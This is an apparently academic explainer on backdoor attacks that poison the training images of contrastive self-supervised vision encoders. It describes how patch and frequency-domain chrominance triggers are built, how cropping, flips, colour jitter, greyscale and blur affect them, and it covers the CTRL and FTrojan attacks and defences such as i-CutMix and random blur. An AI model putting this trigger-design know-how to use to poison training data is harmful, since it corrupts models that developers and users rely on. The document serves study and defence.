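# Frequency-domain backdoor triggers that survive image augmentation in contrastive self-supervised learning

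## Contrastive training, poisoned images and spatial frequencies

Contrastive learning trains a neural network, called an encoder, on unlabelled images. The encoder turns each image into a feature vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Training pulls together the vectors of two randomly altered copies of the same image, and some methods also push the vectors of different images apart. Unlabelled images are cheaper than labelled ones, so developers can train encoders on very large collections from the public web and then train a small classifier on the feature vectors for their specific task.

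That source of data makes a backdoor attack possible. An attacker adds altered images to the training collection so that the model behaves normally on ordinary pictures but produces an output the attacker chose whenever a particular pattern, the trigger, is present. A patch trigger occupies one small square of the image, while a spectral trigger changes the strength of selected spatial frequencies, which spreads a faint repeating pattern over the whole image. The random alterations in contrastive training should hinder both kinds, because a pattern that cropping or recolouring removes can have little effect on the encoder. Experiments since 2022 have found faint colour patterns that survive enough of this processing to work as triggers, invisible patterns that fail, and changes to the processing that defeat the working triggers.

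### Learning from two views

The plainest of the methods is SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*. Training goes through the images in batches. For each image in a batch of $N$, the program makes two copies and applies random changes, or augmentations, to each. Each altered copy is a view, and the two views of one image form a positive pair. The encoder maps every view to its features, and a small extra network, the projection head, maps those features to a shorter vector $z$. For a positive pair $(i, j)$ the loss, which training tries to make small, is

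$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

Here sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, and $\tau$ is a constant that sets how strongly the loss responds to differences in similarity. The sum in the denominator runs over the other $2N-1$ views in the batch. The loss falls as $z_i$ moves closer to its partner and farther from the views of the other images, which are called its negatives.

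BYOL and SimSiam train without negatives, so they risk collapse, in which the encoder gives the same vector for every image. Such an encoder would match every positive pair perfectly but be useless. To avoid this, *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (Grill, Strub et al., 2020) uses two networks. The online network receives one view and, through an added predictor, learns to predict the target network's output for the other view. Gradient descent adjusts only the online network. The target network's weights are a slow moving average of the online network's. At the start of training, each update combines 99.6% of the target's old weights with 0.4% of the online network's.

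*Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* (Chen and He, 2020) introduced SimSiam, an even simpler method that removes the slow average and passes both views through one shared encoder. One side has a predictor, and the other has a "stop-gradient", which makes the training step treat that side's output as a fixed number. The features supported 67.7% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, but without the stop-gradient the outputs collapsed and accuracy fell to 0.1%, the same as guessing.

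Strictly speaking, only SimCLR is contrastive, because only SimCLR contrasts different images. The backdoor literature generally uses the word for all three methods. For research on backdoors, it matters more that all three losses fall when the features of an image stay the same under augmentation. Anything present in both views can help to match them, whether it is a dog's ear or a pattern that an attacker added.

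Researchers usually test a trained encoder by freezing it and using labelled images to fit a linear classifier on its features. Li, Pang and colleagues (2022), who introduced the best-known spectral trigger for this setting in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, instead trained a two-layer classifier on 50 labelled images per class. The labelled images in this second stage are clean, so a backdoor can affect the classifier's predictions only through the encoder's features.

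### The augmentation recipe

The main experiments of Li and colleagues apply four augmentations to each view.

| Augmentation | Strength | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Random crop, resized to full size | 0.2 to 1.0 of the image area | every view |
| Horizontal flip | mirror image | 0.5 (the usual software default) |
| Colour jitter | brightness 0.4, contrast 0.4, saturation 0.4, hue 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Greyscale | all colour removed | 0.2 |

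At a strength of 0.4, the software multiplies brightness, contrast or saturation by a random factor between 0.6 and 1.4. At a hue strength of 0.1, it rotates the colours by up to a tenth of the colour circle in either direction. A crop may keep only a fifth of the picture's area. On a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, a square crop of that size is about 14 pixels wide, and the software then stretches it back to 32.

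The recipe contains no blur, although the papers that introduced two of the three training methods used it. For ImageNet photographs, Chen and colleagues cropped to as little as 8% of the area and half the time applied Gaussian blur, which averages each pixel with its neighbours. Grill and colleagues also used blur and added solarization, which inverts the brighter pixels. A success rate "on BYOL" in the backdoor literature may therefore refer to BYOL's loss with milder augmentations than the original method used. This difference matters for a trigger made of fine patterns, because blur weakens them.

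### What the attacker can and cannot do

The usual scenario starts with data that nobody checks. In *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Saha, Tejankar and colleagues pointed to SEER, an encoder whose developers trained it on a billion public Instagram pictures, and observed that inspecting such a collection would cost about as much as labelling it, the very expense that self-supervised training exists to avoid. Their attack runs in four steps:

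1. The attacker picks a target class, adds the trigger to some pictures of that class, and gets them into the collection.
2. The victim trains an encoder on the collection without labels.
3. The victim, or anyone who downloads the encoder, fits a classifier on clean labelled images.
4. The attacker adds the trigger to a picture of something else, and the classifier assigns it to the target class.

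The attacker in this account never touches the training program. Li and colleagues assume the same, and also that the attacker knows neither the design of the encoder and classifier nor how the victim trains them. Kuniyilh and Machacy (2026) found in their review, *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning*, that most attacks assume a similarly limited attacker, who can poison only a small part of the data or who controls a few of the participants when several parties train a model together.

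Contrastive training uses no labels, so the attacker has none to falsify. A poisoned picture of a truck still shows a truck, and a reviewer looking for mislabelled images would find nothing wrong with it. The attacker does need pictures of the target class and a way to edit the input at test time. A spectral trigger covers every pixel, so the attacker must edit the digital file and cannot just put a sticker on a physical object.

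### Success rates and poisoning rates

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images that the classifier assigns to the target class. Clean accuracy is the classifier's accuracy on test images without the trigger. A successful attack has a high ASR and keeps clean accuracy close to that of an unpoisoned model, because a large drop would reveal the backdoor.

Li and colleagues add the trigger to the entire test set, including images that already belong to the target class, so the baseline ASR is above zero. A model that ignored the trigger would still assign about 10% of the images to the target on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten equal classes, and about 1% on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, which have a hundred classes each. Their measurements on encoders trained without poison were close to these rates: 9.9% to 12.2% on CIFAR-10, 0.5% to 1.1% on CIFAR-100,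 and 1.4% to 1.6% on ImageNet-100. An ASR of 11% would therefore be a failed attack on CIFAR-10 but a real, if modest, effect on CIFAR-100.

Clean accuracy is best judged against that of unpoisoned encoders, since these are small encoders on hard tasks. The unpoisoned encoders reached 79% to 82% on CIFAR-10, 48% to 52% on CIFAR-100 and 41% to 45% on ImageNet-100. Li and colleagues write that they drew the classifier's 50 training images per class from the test set, then measured clean accuracy on the full test set. Taken literally, this means the classifier was trained on 5% of the test set for CIFAR-10, half of it for CIFAR-100, and all of it for ImageNet-100, which has only 50 test images per class. That would inflate clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100. It affects the ASR less directly, because none of the classifier's training images carries the trigger.

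The poisoning rate is the share of all training images that carry the trigger. Many experiments use 1%, which is not small for some datasets.

| Dataset | Training images | Images per class | 1% of all images | As a share of the target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 5,000 | 500 | one tenth |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 500 | 500 | the whole class |
| ImageNet-100 | 130,000 | about 1,300 | 1,300 | about the whole class |

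On CIFAR-10 the encoder still trains on 4,500 clean pictures of the target class. On the other two datasets, it trains on almost none if the poisoned pictures replace the originals. The trigger then appears in the target class as consistently as anything else in the pictures. Poisoning nearly the whole class is hard to reconcile with the assumption that the attacker has only a small set of target-class images. Attacks at a 1% poisoning rate are therefore rather different on CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10.

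Papers also measure the amount of poisoned data differently. Saha and colleagues report an "injection rate", the share of the target class that is poisoned, so a rate of 1.00 on ImageNet-100 is about 1% of the whole training set, and a rate of 0.50, some 650 images, is about 0.5%. Li and colleagues report the share of the whole training set, but at one point they equate 0.5% of 50,000 images with 100 images, when the correct figure is 250.

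### Colour channels and spatial frequencies

Computers usually store a colour picture as red, green and blue values for each pixel. The YCbCr colour space stores the same information as one brightness channel and two colour channels. The brightness channel, Y, is called luminance and is a weighted average of red, green and blue. The colour channels, Cb and Cr, are called chrominance and measure how far blue and red differ from the brightness. In a grey pixel, neither differs. People notice small changes in chrominance much less readily than small changes in brightness, so Li and colleagues put their trigger in Cb and Cr. Other work uses YUV, a closely related colour space that also separates brightness from colour.

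The second change of description concerns space. The discrete cosine transform (DCT) rewrites a channel as a sum of fixed cosine patterns and records how much of each pattern the channel contains. Let $f(i,j)$ be the value of the channel at pixel $(i,j)$ in an image of $M$ by $N$ pixels. In the form that Yue, Liang and colleagues (2022) give in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks Using Data Poisoning in the Frequency Domain*, the strength of the pattern with index $(u,v)$ is

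$$F(u,v) = \sum_{i=0}^{M-1} \sum_{j=0}^{N-1} f(i,j)\, G(i,j,u,v)$$

where the pattern $G$ is the product of two waves, one for each direction of the image:

$$G(i,j,u,v) = a_u(i)\, b_v(j), \qquad a_u(i) = c(u)\cos\frac{\pi u\,(2i+1)}{2M}, \qquad b_v(j) = c(v)\cos\frac{\pi v\,(2j+1)}{2N}$$

The constant $c(u)$ is $\sqrt{1/M}$ when $u = 0$ and $\sqrt{2/M}$ otherwise, and $c(v)$ is the same with $N$ in place of $M$. Nothing is lost on the way. Multiplying each pattern by its strength and adding them all up returns the original channel:

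$$f(i,j) = \sum_{\text{all } (u,v)} F(u,v)\, G(i,j,u,v)$$

Under the inverse formula, adding a trigger magnitude $m$ to a single coefficient $F(u,v)$ changes each pixel by $m\,G(i,j,u,v)$, so the whole image receives a weak copy of one cosine pattern. On a 32 by 32 image with $u$ and $v$ both above zero, $c(u)\,c(v)$ equals 1/16, so a magnitude of 16 changes each pixel of the channel by at most one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

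Each index counts the half-waves from one edge of the image to the other, so a pattern with index $u$ goes through $u/2$ full waves. On a 32 by 32 image, each index runs from 0 to 31.

The $(0,0)$ component shifts the whole channel uniformly. The lowest nonzero frequencies change gradually across the picture. The pattern at $(0,1)$ is a single gentle slope from one side to the other, which in the Cb channel would appear as a bluish tint fading into a yellowish one. Yue and colleagues note that in ordinary pictures, low frequencies correspond to smooth regions and high frequencies to edges.

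At $(16,16)$, near the middle of the range, eight full waves fit across the picture in each direction. Each wave is four pixels long, so the pattern is a checkerboard with squares two pixels wide.

The highest frequency, $(31,31)$, changes sign at every pixel, forming the finest checkerboard the grid can hold. The pattern is strongest at the centre and almost vanishes at the borders because 15.5 waves fit across the image, half a wave short of 16.

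## What each augmentation does to a patch and to a repeating colour pattern

Cropping is the main obstacle for a small patch, because a crop can exclude the patch. A faint colour pattern that fills the image survives cropping in an altered form, but greyscale conversion removes it and blur can remove most of it.

### The patch attack and its success rates

The patches that Saha and colleagues used in 2022 are small, soft-edged squares, each made by enlarging a random 4 by 4 grid of colours to 50 by 50 pixels. They pasted one patch at random positions on half the pictures of a single ImageNet-100 class, or 0.5% of the training set. They fitted the linear classifier on a clean 1% of the labelled pictures. Then they pasted the patch on every test picture and counted how many pictures of other classes the classifier assigned to the target class.

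They ran this test on several training methods. MoCo v2 is a contrastive method that takes its negatives from a queue of 65,536 earlier feature vectors. MSF works like BYOL but also pulls a picture's features towards those of its nearest neighbours. Jigsaw and RotNet are older methods that don't match views. Jigsaw trains the network to predict the order of shuffled tiles, and RotNet trains it to predict the angle of a rotated picture. The table gives the counts as shares of the 4,950 test pictures from other classes, averaged over ten pairs of target class and patch.

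| Method | Matches two views | Success rate, unpoisoned encoder | Success rate, poisoned encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | yes | 0.5% | 9.3% |
| BYOL | yes | 0.3% | 29.1% |
| MSF | yes | 0.3% | 16.8% |
| Jigsaw | no | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| RotNet | no | 1.0% | 1.3% |

The success rate varied widely between targets. On BYOL it was 5.8% for "vacuum cleaner" and 74.4% for "gas mask". Each target had its own patch, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the class from that of the colours. Training the classifier on 10% of the labels instead of 1% raised the average success rate to 12.2% on MoCo v2, 37.8% on BYOL and 30.1% on MSF.

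The success rate also depended heavily on the number of poisoned pictures. On MoCo v2, poisoning the whole target class, which is 1% of the training set, raised the success rate to 34%. At 0.05%, or about 65 pictures, the poisoned encoder was almost indistinguishable from a clean one.

Li and colleagues say this attack succeeds at most 2% of the time on ImageNet-100. That figure fits the results for Jigsaw and RotNet but not the averages for the three methods that match views.

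*Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2023) later replicated the experiment with the same ten pairs and 0.5% poisoning rate, and measured higher rates of 14.2% on MoCo v2 and 42.0% on BYOL. Both are roughly one and a half times the original figures, so a gap of that size between two papers need not reflect a better or worse trigger. With MoCo v3, a newer version of MoCo, and a larger transformer encoder, the rate was 34.5% at 0.5% poisoning and 51.2% at 1%.

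Pasting the patch five times on each poisoned picture, so that the copies covered about a quarter of the area, raised the success rate on MoCo v3 only from 34.5% to 40.3%.

### Why the patch has to be in both views

In an early version of their paper, Saha and colleagues gave cropping as the reason the attack works. One view of a poisoned dog picture might contain the patch while the other shows only the dog, and matching the two would teach the encoder to treat the patch as a sign of a dog.

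The final version drops the explanation that one-sided pairs cause the backdoor, because an experiment gave evidence against it. Saha and colleagues changed MoCo v2 so that one randomly chosen view of each poisoned picture came from the patched copy and the other from the clean original. Under that explanation, this should have been an ideal attack, but the average number of false positives fell from 461 to 52, against 23 for an unpoisoned encoder. Adding the patch to both views of pictures from random classes, to encourage the encoder to learn the patch's appearance, did not help, and the count was 47.

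The loss may explain this result. If the patch is in only one view, the encoder can match the two views best by ignoring it. If the patch is in both, it helps the encoder match them, and a rigid square of colour is easy to detect. The experiment covers one training method and one kind of trigger, but it suggests counting the pairs in which both views contain the trigger, not just the number of views that contain it.

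### How often a crop keeps the patch

Counting positions gives the odds for a small picture. The percentages here are calculations, not measurements from a paper. A patch of 5 by 5 pixels can sit in 28 positions along each side of a 32 by 32 picture. A crop of half the width, 16 pixels, contains the whole patch for 12 of those positions. The chance that a randomly placed patch survives whole in one view is therefore

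$$\left(\frac{12}{28}\right)^2 \approx 18\%$$

Half-width crops are close to the smallest in the usual recipe, where a crop covers 20% to 100% of the image's area. The table also gives averages over that whole range, assuming for simplicity that every crop is square.

| Position of the patch | Whole in one view, half-width crop | Whole in one view, all crop sizes | Whole in both views, all crop sizes |
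|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 18% | 56% | about 37% |
| Centre | 50% | 93% | 87% |
| Lower-right corner | 0.3% | 8% | 0.6% |

A patch in the corner survives cropping poorly because a crop includes the whole patch only when it reaches that corner. A half-width crop can start at 17 positions along each side, and only one position along each side reaches the corner. A randomly placed patch does better because it sometimes lands near the centre, where most crops include it.

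Li and colleagues' experiments match this pattern. They compared patch attacks at a 1% poisoning rate, with a patch of about 5 by 5 pixels. The success rates on CIFAR-10, where chance is about 10%, were as follows.

| Patch position | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 33.2% | 46.2% | 53.1% |
| Fixed in the lower-right corner | 10.5% | 11.2% | 10.7% |

A patch fixed in the corner did no better than chance, as expected when fewer than one pair in a hundred contains the whole trigger in both views. Li and colleagues ran this comparison to test their view that augmentation distorts patches and wastes much of the poisoned data. The result supports that view, but the comparison covers only the worst position. They did not report a success rate for a patch fixed at the centre, where cropping should do little harm.

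The random patch was weaker on the harder datasets, at 4.2% to 6.3% on CIFAR-100 and 5.5% to 10.2% on ImageNet-100. The ImageNet-100 figures are lower than those Tejankar and colleagues found, even though the poisoning rate was as high or higher, but the set-ups differ in several ways. Li and colleagues shrank the photographs to 64 by 64 pixels, where a 5 by 5 patch would cover 0.6% of the area. Tejankar and colleagues used a patch that covered about 5%, and they left a margin of a quarter of the picture on every side. On a picture 224 pixels wide, that margin raises the patch's chance of surviving a half-width crop from 13% to 30%, again by calculation.

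Tejankar and colleagues also weakened patch triggers with i-CutMix, an augmentation that pastes a piece of another training picture into each picture. It cut the attack's success rate on MoCo v3 from 34.5% to 4.9% at 0.5% poisoning, and on BYOL from 42.0% to 7.4%. Covering the trigger does not seem to explain the drop, because pasting a black box instead hardly changed the number of false positives for one target class, which was 1,333 against 1,412 with no pasting. Random noise did no better. Pieces of real pictures reduced the count to 268, and to 104 with a simpler loss.

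Their explanation is that the encoder can no longer rely on any small region and has to use the whole picture. If that is right, i-CutMix might do much less against a trigger that fills the whole picture, but they tested it only on patches.

### Crop and resize lower the frequency

The other kind of trigger is a single cosine pattern in a chrominance channel. Along one side of the picture, its value is proportional to $\cos(\pi u x/N)$, where $N$ is the picture's width, $u$ is the pattern's index, and $x = i + \tfrac12$ is the centre of pixel $i$.

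A crop that starts $o$ pixels from the edge and has side $s$ cuts out part of this wave, and the software then stretches the part to the full width. A point at $x'$ in the finished view comes from the point $x = o + x's/N$ in the original. Substituting this into the cosine gives

$$\cos\frac{\pi u x}{N} = \cos\left(\frac{\pi u' x'}{N} + \varphi\right), \qquad u' = u\,\frac{s}{N}, \qquad \varphi = \frac{\pi u\, o}{N}$$

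The wave still spans the view, but its index has fallen from $u$ to $u'$ and it has shifted sideways by the phase $\varphi$. Every crop contains part of the pattern because the pattern covers the whole picture.

The drop in frequency can be large. The next table gives the new index for square crops, rounded to the nearest whole number. The examples are indices 15 and 31, which Li and colleagues use in their trigger.

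| Crop area | Side of the crop as a share of the width | Index 31 becomes | Index 15 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 31 | 15 |
| 0.6 | 0.77 | 24 | 12 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 14 | 7 |

At the smallest crop size, a wave about two pixels long becomes between four and five pixels long. Two views of one picture usually have crops of different sizes, so the encoder receives the trigger at two scales and has to match them.

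Standard software also varies the crop's width-to-height ratio between 3:4 and 4:3. At a crop area of 0.2, the widest crop turns the pattern (31,31) into one with an index of about 16 in one direction and 12 in the other, so the squares of the checkerboard become oblong.

The phase changes even more easily than the frequency. Moving the crop by one pixel shifts the wave by 84 degrees for index 15 and by 174 degrees for index 31, which is almost enough to swap its peaks and troughs. So the places where the colour is strongest are close to random from one view to the next.

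Resizing also weakens fine patterns. The usual method, bilinear interpolation, fills in new pixels with weighted averages of their neighbours. When a small crop is stretched well beyond its original size, this averaging multiplies a wave with $f = u/2N$ cycles per pixel by

$$\left(\frac{\sin \pi f}{\pi f}\right)^2$$

For index 15 on a 32-pixel picture, the factor is 0.83 in each direction, so the pattern (15,15) keeps about 69% of its strength. For index 31 the factor is 0.43, and (31,31) keeps about 19%. Some of the lost strength reappears as extra waves. At a crop area of 0.2, index 31 becomes a wave near index 14 with a second, almost equally strong wave near index 15. The two waves drift in and out of step, which gives the texture alternating strong and weak bands. A crop therefore leaves the pattern in the view but can weaken it, and the finest pattern weakens most.

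### Flips reverse some patterns

A horizontal flip swaps pixel $i$ with pixel $N-1-i$, so $x$ becomes $N - x$. For a whole-number index,

$$\cos\frac{\pi u (N-x)}{N} = (-1)^u \cos\frac{\pi u x}{N}$$

A horizontal flip leaves a pattern with an even horizontal index unchanged, because the pattern is symmetrical. It reverses the sign of a pattern with an odd horizontal index, so if the pattern made a pixel slightly bluer, it now makes that pixel slightly yellower. Both 15 and 31 are odd, so flipping the uncropped picture reverses the sign of the patterns (15,15) and (31,31).

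Half the time, one view of a picture is flipped and the other is not. Without cropping, the patterns in those two views would be exact opposites at every pixel. An encoder that compared pixels would find no match between them, but as textures they have the same wavelength, colours and strength. Cropping already gives the wave an arbitrary phase, and flipping only changes that phase to another arbitrary one.

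### Colour jitter changes strength and hue

Colour jitter changes the colours of pixels without moving them, so a repeating pattern keeps its spatial frequency. However, jitter can make a chrominance pattern several times stronger or weaker.

A change of brightness multiplies red, green and blue, and therefore also the chrominance, by the same factor $b$. A change of contrast by a factor $c$ mixes the picture with a uniform grey. The grey has no chrominance of its own, so the pattern's strength changes by $c$. Saturation mixes each pixel with its own grey version and multiplies the chrominance by a third factor, $q$. The combined gain is

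$$g = b\,c\,q$$

Each factor lies between 0.6 and 1.4, so the gain ranges from $0.6^3 \approx 0.2$ to $1.4^3 \approx 2.7$, reaching either end only when all three factors are at the same extreme. If each factor is uniformly distributed over its range, the gain averages 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.4.

This changes the colourfulness of the whole picture, so the trigger does not become fainter relative to the other colours. The pattern weakens only where a pixel value would go past the end of the scale and the software cuts off the excess. For example, a strong increase in brightness can flatten the ripple in a part of the sky that was already nearly white.

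Hue jitter rotates colours by up to 36 degrees in either direction. If this is approximated as a rotation in the Cb-Cr plane, a pattern purely in Cb keeps at least 81% of its original strength there (cos 36°) and gains up to 59% of that strength in Cr (sin 36°). A blue and yellow ripple therefore shifts to a different pair of opposing colours.

Real software only approximates a rotation of that plane. It usually changes hue in a colour system that holds the largest of a pixel's red, green and blue values fixed. This can alter the brightness slightly, so a little of a pure colour ripple can leak into the luminance channel. Jitter therefore leaves a coloured texture in the view, but neither its colour nor its strength reliably identifies the trigger.

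### Greyscale removes the pattern from some pairs

Greyscale conversion removes a pattern that exists only in chrominance, whatever its frequency or strength. A patch survives as a grey version of its shape because its colours also differ in brightness.

The recipe converts each view with a probability of 0.2, independently of the other view. The outcomes for a pair are then:

| Colour pattern present in | Calculation | Share of pairs |
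|---|---|---|
| Both views | $0.8 \times 0.8$ | 64% |
| One view | $2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2$ | 32% |
| Neither view | $0.2 \times 0.2$ | 4% |

If the result of the one-view experiment on patches also holds for colour patterns, the attack depends mostly on the 64% of pairs. The 32% may even weaken the attack, since the encoder can match those pairs best by ignoring the colour pattern.

The random 5 by 5 patch is whole in both views in about 37% of pairs, so the colour pattern's advantage on this count is less than twofold. A partly cropped patch may still have some effect, and the comparison ignores how strongly the encoder responds to each trigger. Cropping is a much better explanation for the corner patch's failure than for why a random patch should do worse than a colour pattern.

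Whether greyscale conversion erases a trigger added only in chrominance can depend on how the software calculates luminance from red, green and blue, which papers seldom specify. Two sets of weights are in common use. Many image programs use the older weights of 0.299, 0.587 and 0.114, while *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against Backdoor Attacks On SSL* (Satpathy, Nilaksh and Rajwade, 2024) gives the newer weights of 0.2126, 0.7152 and 0.0722. If the attacker adds equal ripples to Cb and Cr as defined by the older weights, greyscale conversion with the same weights removes them completely, apart from the effects of rounding and clipped pixel values. Conversion with the newer weights leaves a brightness ripple about a third as strong as the ripple in Cb or Cr.

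### Blur weakens fine patterns most

Blur, which Li and colleagues leave out of their recipe, averages neighbouring pixels, so the peaks and troughs of a fine pattern cancel out.

Satpathy and colleagues set out the effect in general terms. Write the poisoned picture as the clean picture $x$ plus the trigger $t$, and let $k$ be the blur kernel, the small table of weights for the average. Blur is a linear operation, written here with an asterisk, so

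$$k * (x + t) = k * x + k * t$$

The result is a blurred picture plus a blurred trigger. In terms of frequencies, blur multiplies each component of the trigger by the strength of the kernel at that frequency. For a Gaussian kernel, whose weights follow a bell curve of width $\sigma$ pixels, the standard formula for the multiplier along one axis is

$$\exp(-2\pi^2\sigma^2 f^2), \qquad f = \frac{u}{2N}$$

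A two-dimensional pattern is multiplied by one such factor for each axis. The exponent contains the square of the frequency, so the loss grows very quickly as the pattern gets finer. For index 15 on a 32-pixel picture, $f = 15/64 \approx 0.234$. At $\sigma = 1$ the factor is 0.338 and its square is 0.114, so the pattern (15,15) keeps about 11% of its strength.

The table gives the share that remains for three patterns on a 32 by 32 picture. The pattern (1,10) is much smoother, changing slowly in one direction and completing five waves in the other. The shares in the middle column come from adding up the weights of a 3 by 3 kernel, and the others are calculated from the formula.

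| Pattern | $\sigma = 1$, full kernel | $\sigma = 1$, kernel cut to 3 by 3 pixels | $\sigma = 2$, full kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| (31,31) | 0.01% | 0.9% | practically nothing |
| (15,15) | 11% | 26% | 0.02% |
| (1,10) | 61% | 75% | 14% |

Kernel size matters on such small pictures. A 3 by 3 kernel leaves out the noticeable weight that a bell curve with $\sigma = 1$ has two pixels from its centre, so more than twice as much of (15,15) survives. Two experiments that both use "Gaussian blur with $\sigma = 1$" can therefore weaken a trigger by quite different amounts.

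The order of operations matters even more. Training programs usually crop before they blur, and the crop lowers the pattern's frequency. After a crop of 20% of the area, (15,15) becomes roughly (7,7), and a full kernel with $\sigma = 1$ leaves 65% of what reaches it, compared with 11% without the crop. For (31,31) the figure rises from 0.01% to 16%, though the stretching has already weakened that pattern badly. A small crop therefore partly protects a fine pattern from blur, and blur is most effective on views that show nearly the whole picture.

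Programs often blur only some of the views. If they blur each view with probability 0.5, as in the original SimCLR recipe for ImageNet, a quarter of the pairs have no blur in either view. If they also convert each view to greyscale with probability 0.2, both views are unblurred and in colour in 16% of pairs. Smooth patterns depend on those pairs less than fine ones do, because smooth patterns also survive blur.

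Satpathy and colleagues also argue that the encoder learns the trigger because it varies less than the real features of the target class. They blur each view by a random amount, so what remains of the trigger differs from one view to the next. In their account, this removes the trigger's advantage regardless of how much of it remains. They add that clipped pixel values already make the trigger differ slightly between pictures, and that blur amplifies the difference.

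The argument is plausible, but a simple loss of trigger strength could also explain why training with blur sharply reduced the colour trigger's success in the tests. Separating the two explanations would require an experiment that changes one factor and holds the other fixed.

### What the encoder can learn from the surviving pattern

Li and colleagues call spectral triggers resistant to augmentation because they cover the whole picture and repeat across it. A crop still changes the trigger's frequency and phase, and a flip can reverse its sign, so Satpathy and colleagues' description of such a trigger as invariant to spatial transformations is too strong if taken literally.

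An encoder that depended on one exact coefficient would miss the trigger in nearly all of the views that contain it. With square crops drawn evenly from 20% to 100% of the image area, a trigger at index 31 would still round to 31 after the crop is resized in only about 4% of views. A trigger at index 15 would still round to 15 in about 8%.

After augmentation, the repeating pattern is still a fine, regular ripple of opposing colours across the whole image, with a wavelength that varies by a factor of a little over two. ResNet-18, the encoder in most of these experiments, is well suited to detecting such a pattern because it applies the same small filters at every position and averages the results over the whole image at the end. A filter that responds to the ripple does so almost everywhere, and the averaging removes the effect of the ripple's exact position. A patch activates such filters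 in only a few places, so it has to produce a much stronger response there to change the average by the same amount.

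## CTRL, a colour-channel trigger at two fixed frequencies

CTRL (Contrastive TRojan Learning), an attack by Li and colleagues, adds the same two faint cosine patterns to the chrominance of some target-class images. With 1% of the training images poisoned, it succeeded on 62% to 85% of CIFAR-10 test images and 20% to 39% of ImageNet-100 test images. The best-known success rate, 99%, comes from a test in which the pattern was five times as strong as in the training images.

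CTRL relies on both views containing the trigger, which also mattered in the patch experiments. In *Demystifying Self-supervised Trojan Attacks* (2022), the first version of the CTRL paper, Li, Pang and colleagues described the patch attack as dependent on pairs with the patch in only one view. They wanted a trigger that would remain in most views whatever the augmentation, so they borrowed the pattern of FTrojan, an attack on supervised networks.

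### FTrojan, the supervised forerunner

*An Invisible Black-box Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) introduced FTrojan, a trigger designed to be learnable by a network but invisible to a person checking the training images. FTrojan divides each of the two colour channels of YUV into blocks of 32 by 32 pixels and adds a fixed amount to two DCT coefficients in every block. The amount is the same whatever the picture, so every poisoned image receives the same ripple. The attacker also relabels the poisoned images as the target class, so supervised training directly teaches the network to link the ripple to that class.

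With 5% of the training images poisoned, the attack succeeded on more than 99% of triggered test images in all five datasets, which ranged from handwritten digits to faces. Clean accuracy fell by about one percentage point at most. On CIFAR-10, a poisoning rate of 0.1% was already enough for a high success rate. (The averages that Wang and colleagues quote, 98.78% success and a 0.56-point loss of accuracy, don't match their own table, which averages 99.67% and 0.71 points.)

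A version of the attack that changes no labels, which is closer to the contrastive setting, reached 97.7% on CIFAR-10. However, it used a stronger trigger and added extra distortions to the poisoned images, a known way to make their ordinary content harder to learn.

Smoothing was the attack's main weakness. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain*, the preprint of the same work, passed the training images through three kinds of filter. A 3 by 3 Gaussian filter cut the success rate on CIFAR-10 to 26%, but clean accuracy fell from 87% to 70%. They concluded that filtering reduces accuracy too much, but BM3D, a more elaborate noise-removal filter, cut the success rate to below 20% while lowering accuracy by only about five points. They describe filtering only the training images, so if the test images were left unfiltered, the mismatch may explain part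 of the lost accuracy.

### Why colour, and why two frequencies

Both attacks use chrominance mainly to hide the trigger from people. Wang and colleagues add that it might also make the pattern easier for the network to learn, because a change in one colour channel of YUV alters more than one of the red, green and blue values the network receives. On CIFAR-10, the chrominance trigger succeeded 99.97% of the time, compared with 95.99% for the same patterns added directly to red, green and blue.

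Their evidence on visibility is weaker. They measured how much the trigger changes an image by its peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares the largest possible pixel value with the average squared change, so a higher value means a smaller change. Adding the patterns to brightness as well lowered PSNR from 40.9 to 36.5 decibels on CIFAR-10 and to 25.7 on traffic signs, with no gain in success. But the version in red, green and blue scored 45.7 on CIFAR-10, better than the chrominance version, although they describe its fidelity as lower. PSNR weights changes in every colour channel equally, so it cannot test whether people overlook colour changes.

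In contrastive training, chrominance also has a cost, because greyscale conversion removes the ripple.

Wang and colleagues combined two frequencies, (15,15) and (31,31), to guard against filtering. Smoothing removes a fine pattern more easily than a coarse one, but a coarse pattern becomes visible if it is strong.

Li and colleagues kept both frequencies. They also state that, in general, a lower frequency or a larger magnitude makes the attack more effective but easier to notice. The supervised tests in the FTrojan preprint suggest the opposite for frequency. The table gives success rates for some of the frequencies Wang and colleagues tried.

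| Pattern | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| (4,4) | 70.9% | 44.7% |
| (8,8) | 13.7% | 77.1% |
| (12,12) | 90.4% | 96.7% |
| (20,20) | 99.7% | 95.2% |
| (28,28) | 99.9% | 98.7% |

A likely reason is that ordinary pictures already vary a great deal at low frequencies. *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (2021) notes that natural images typically have most of their energy there. A small fixed addition is therefore hard to distinguish from the scene's own colours at low frequencies and stands out more at high ones.

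The advantage of the finer pattern, (31,31), in supervised learning may not carry over to a contrastive encoder, because stretching a small crop weakens it much more than (15,15). The main CTRL experiments use the two patterns together, so they don't show how much each contributes.

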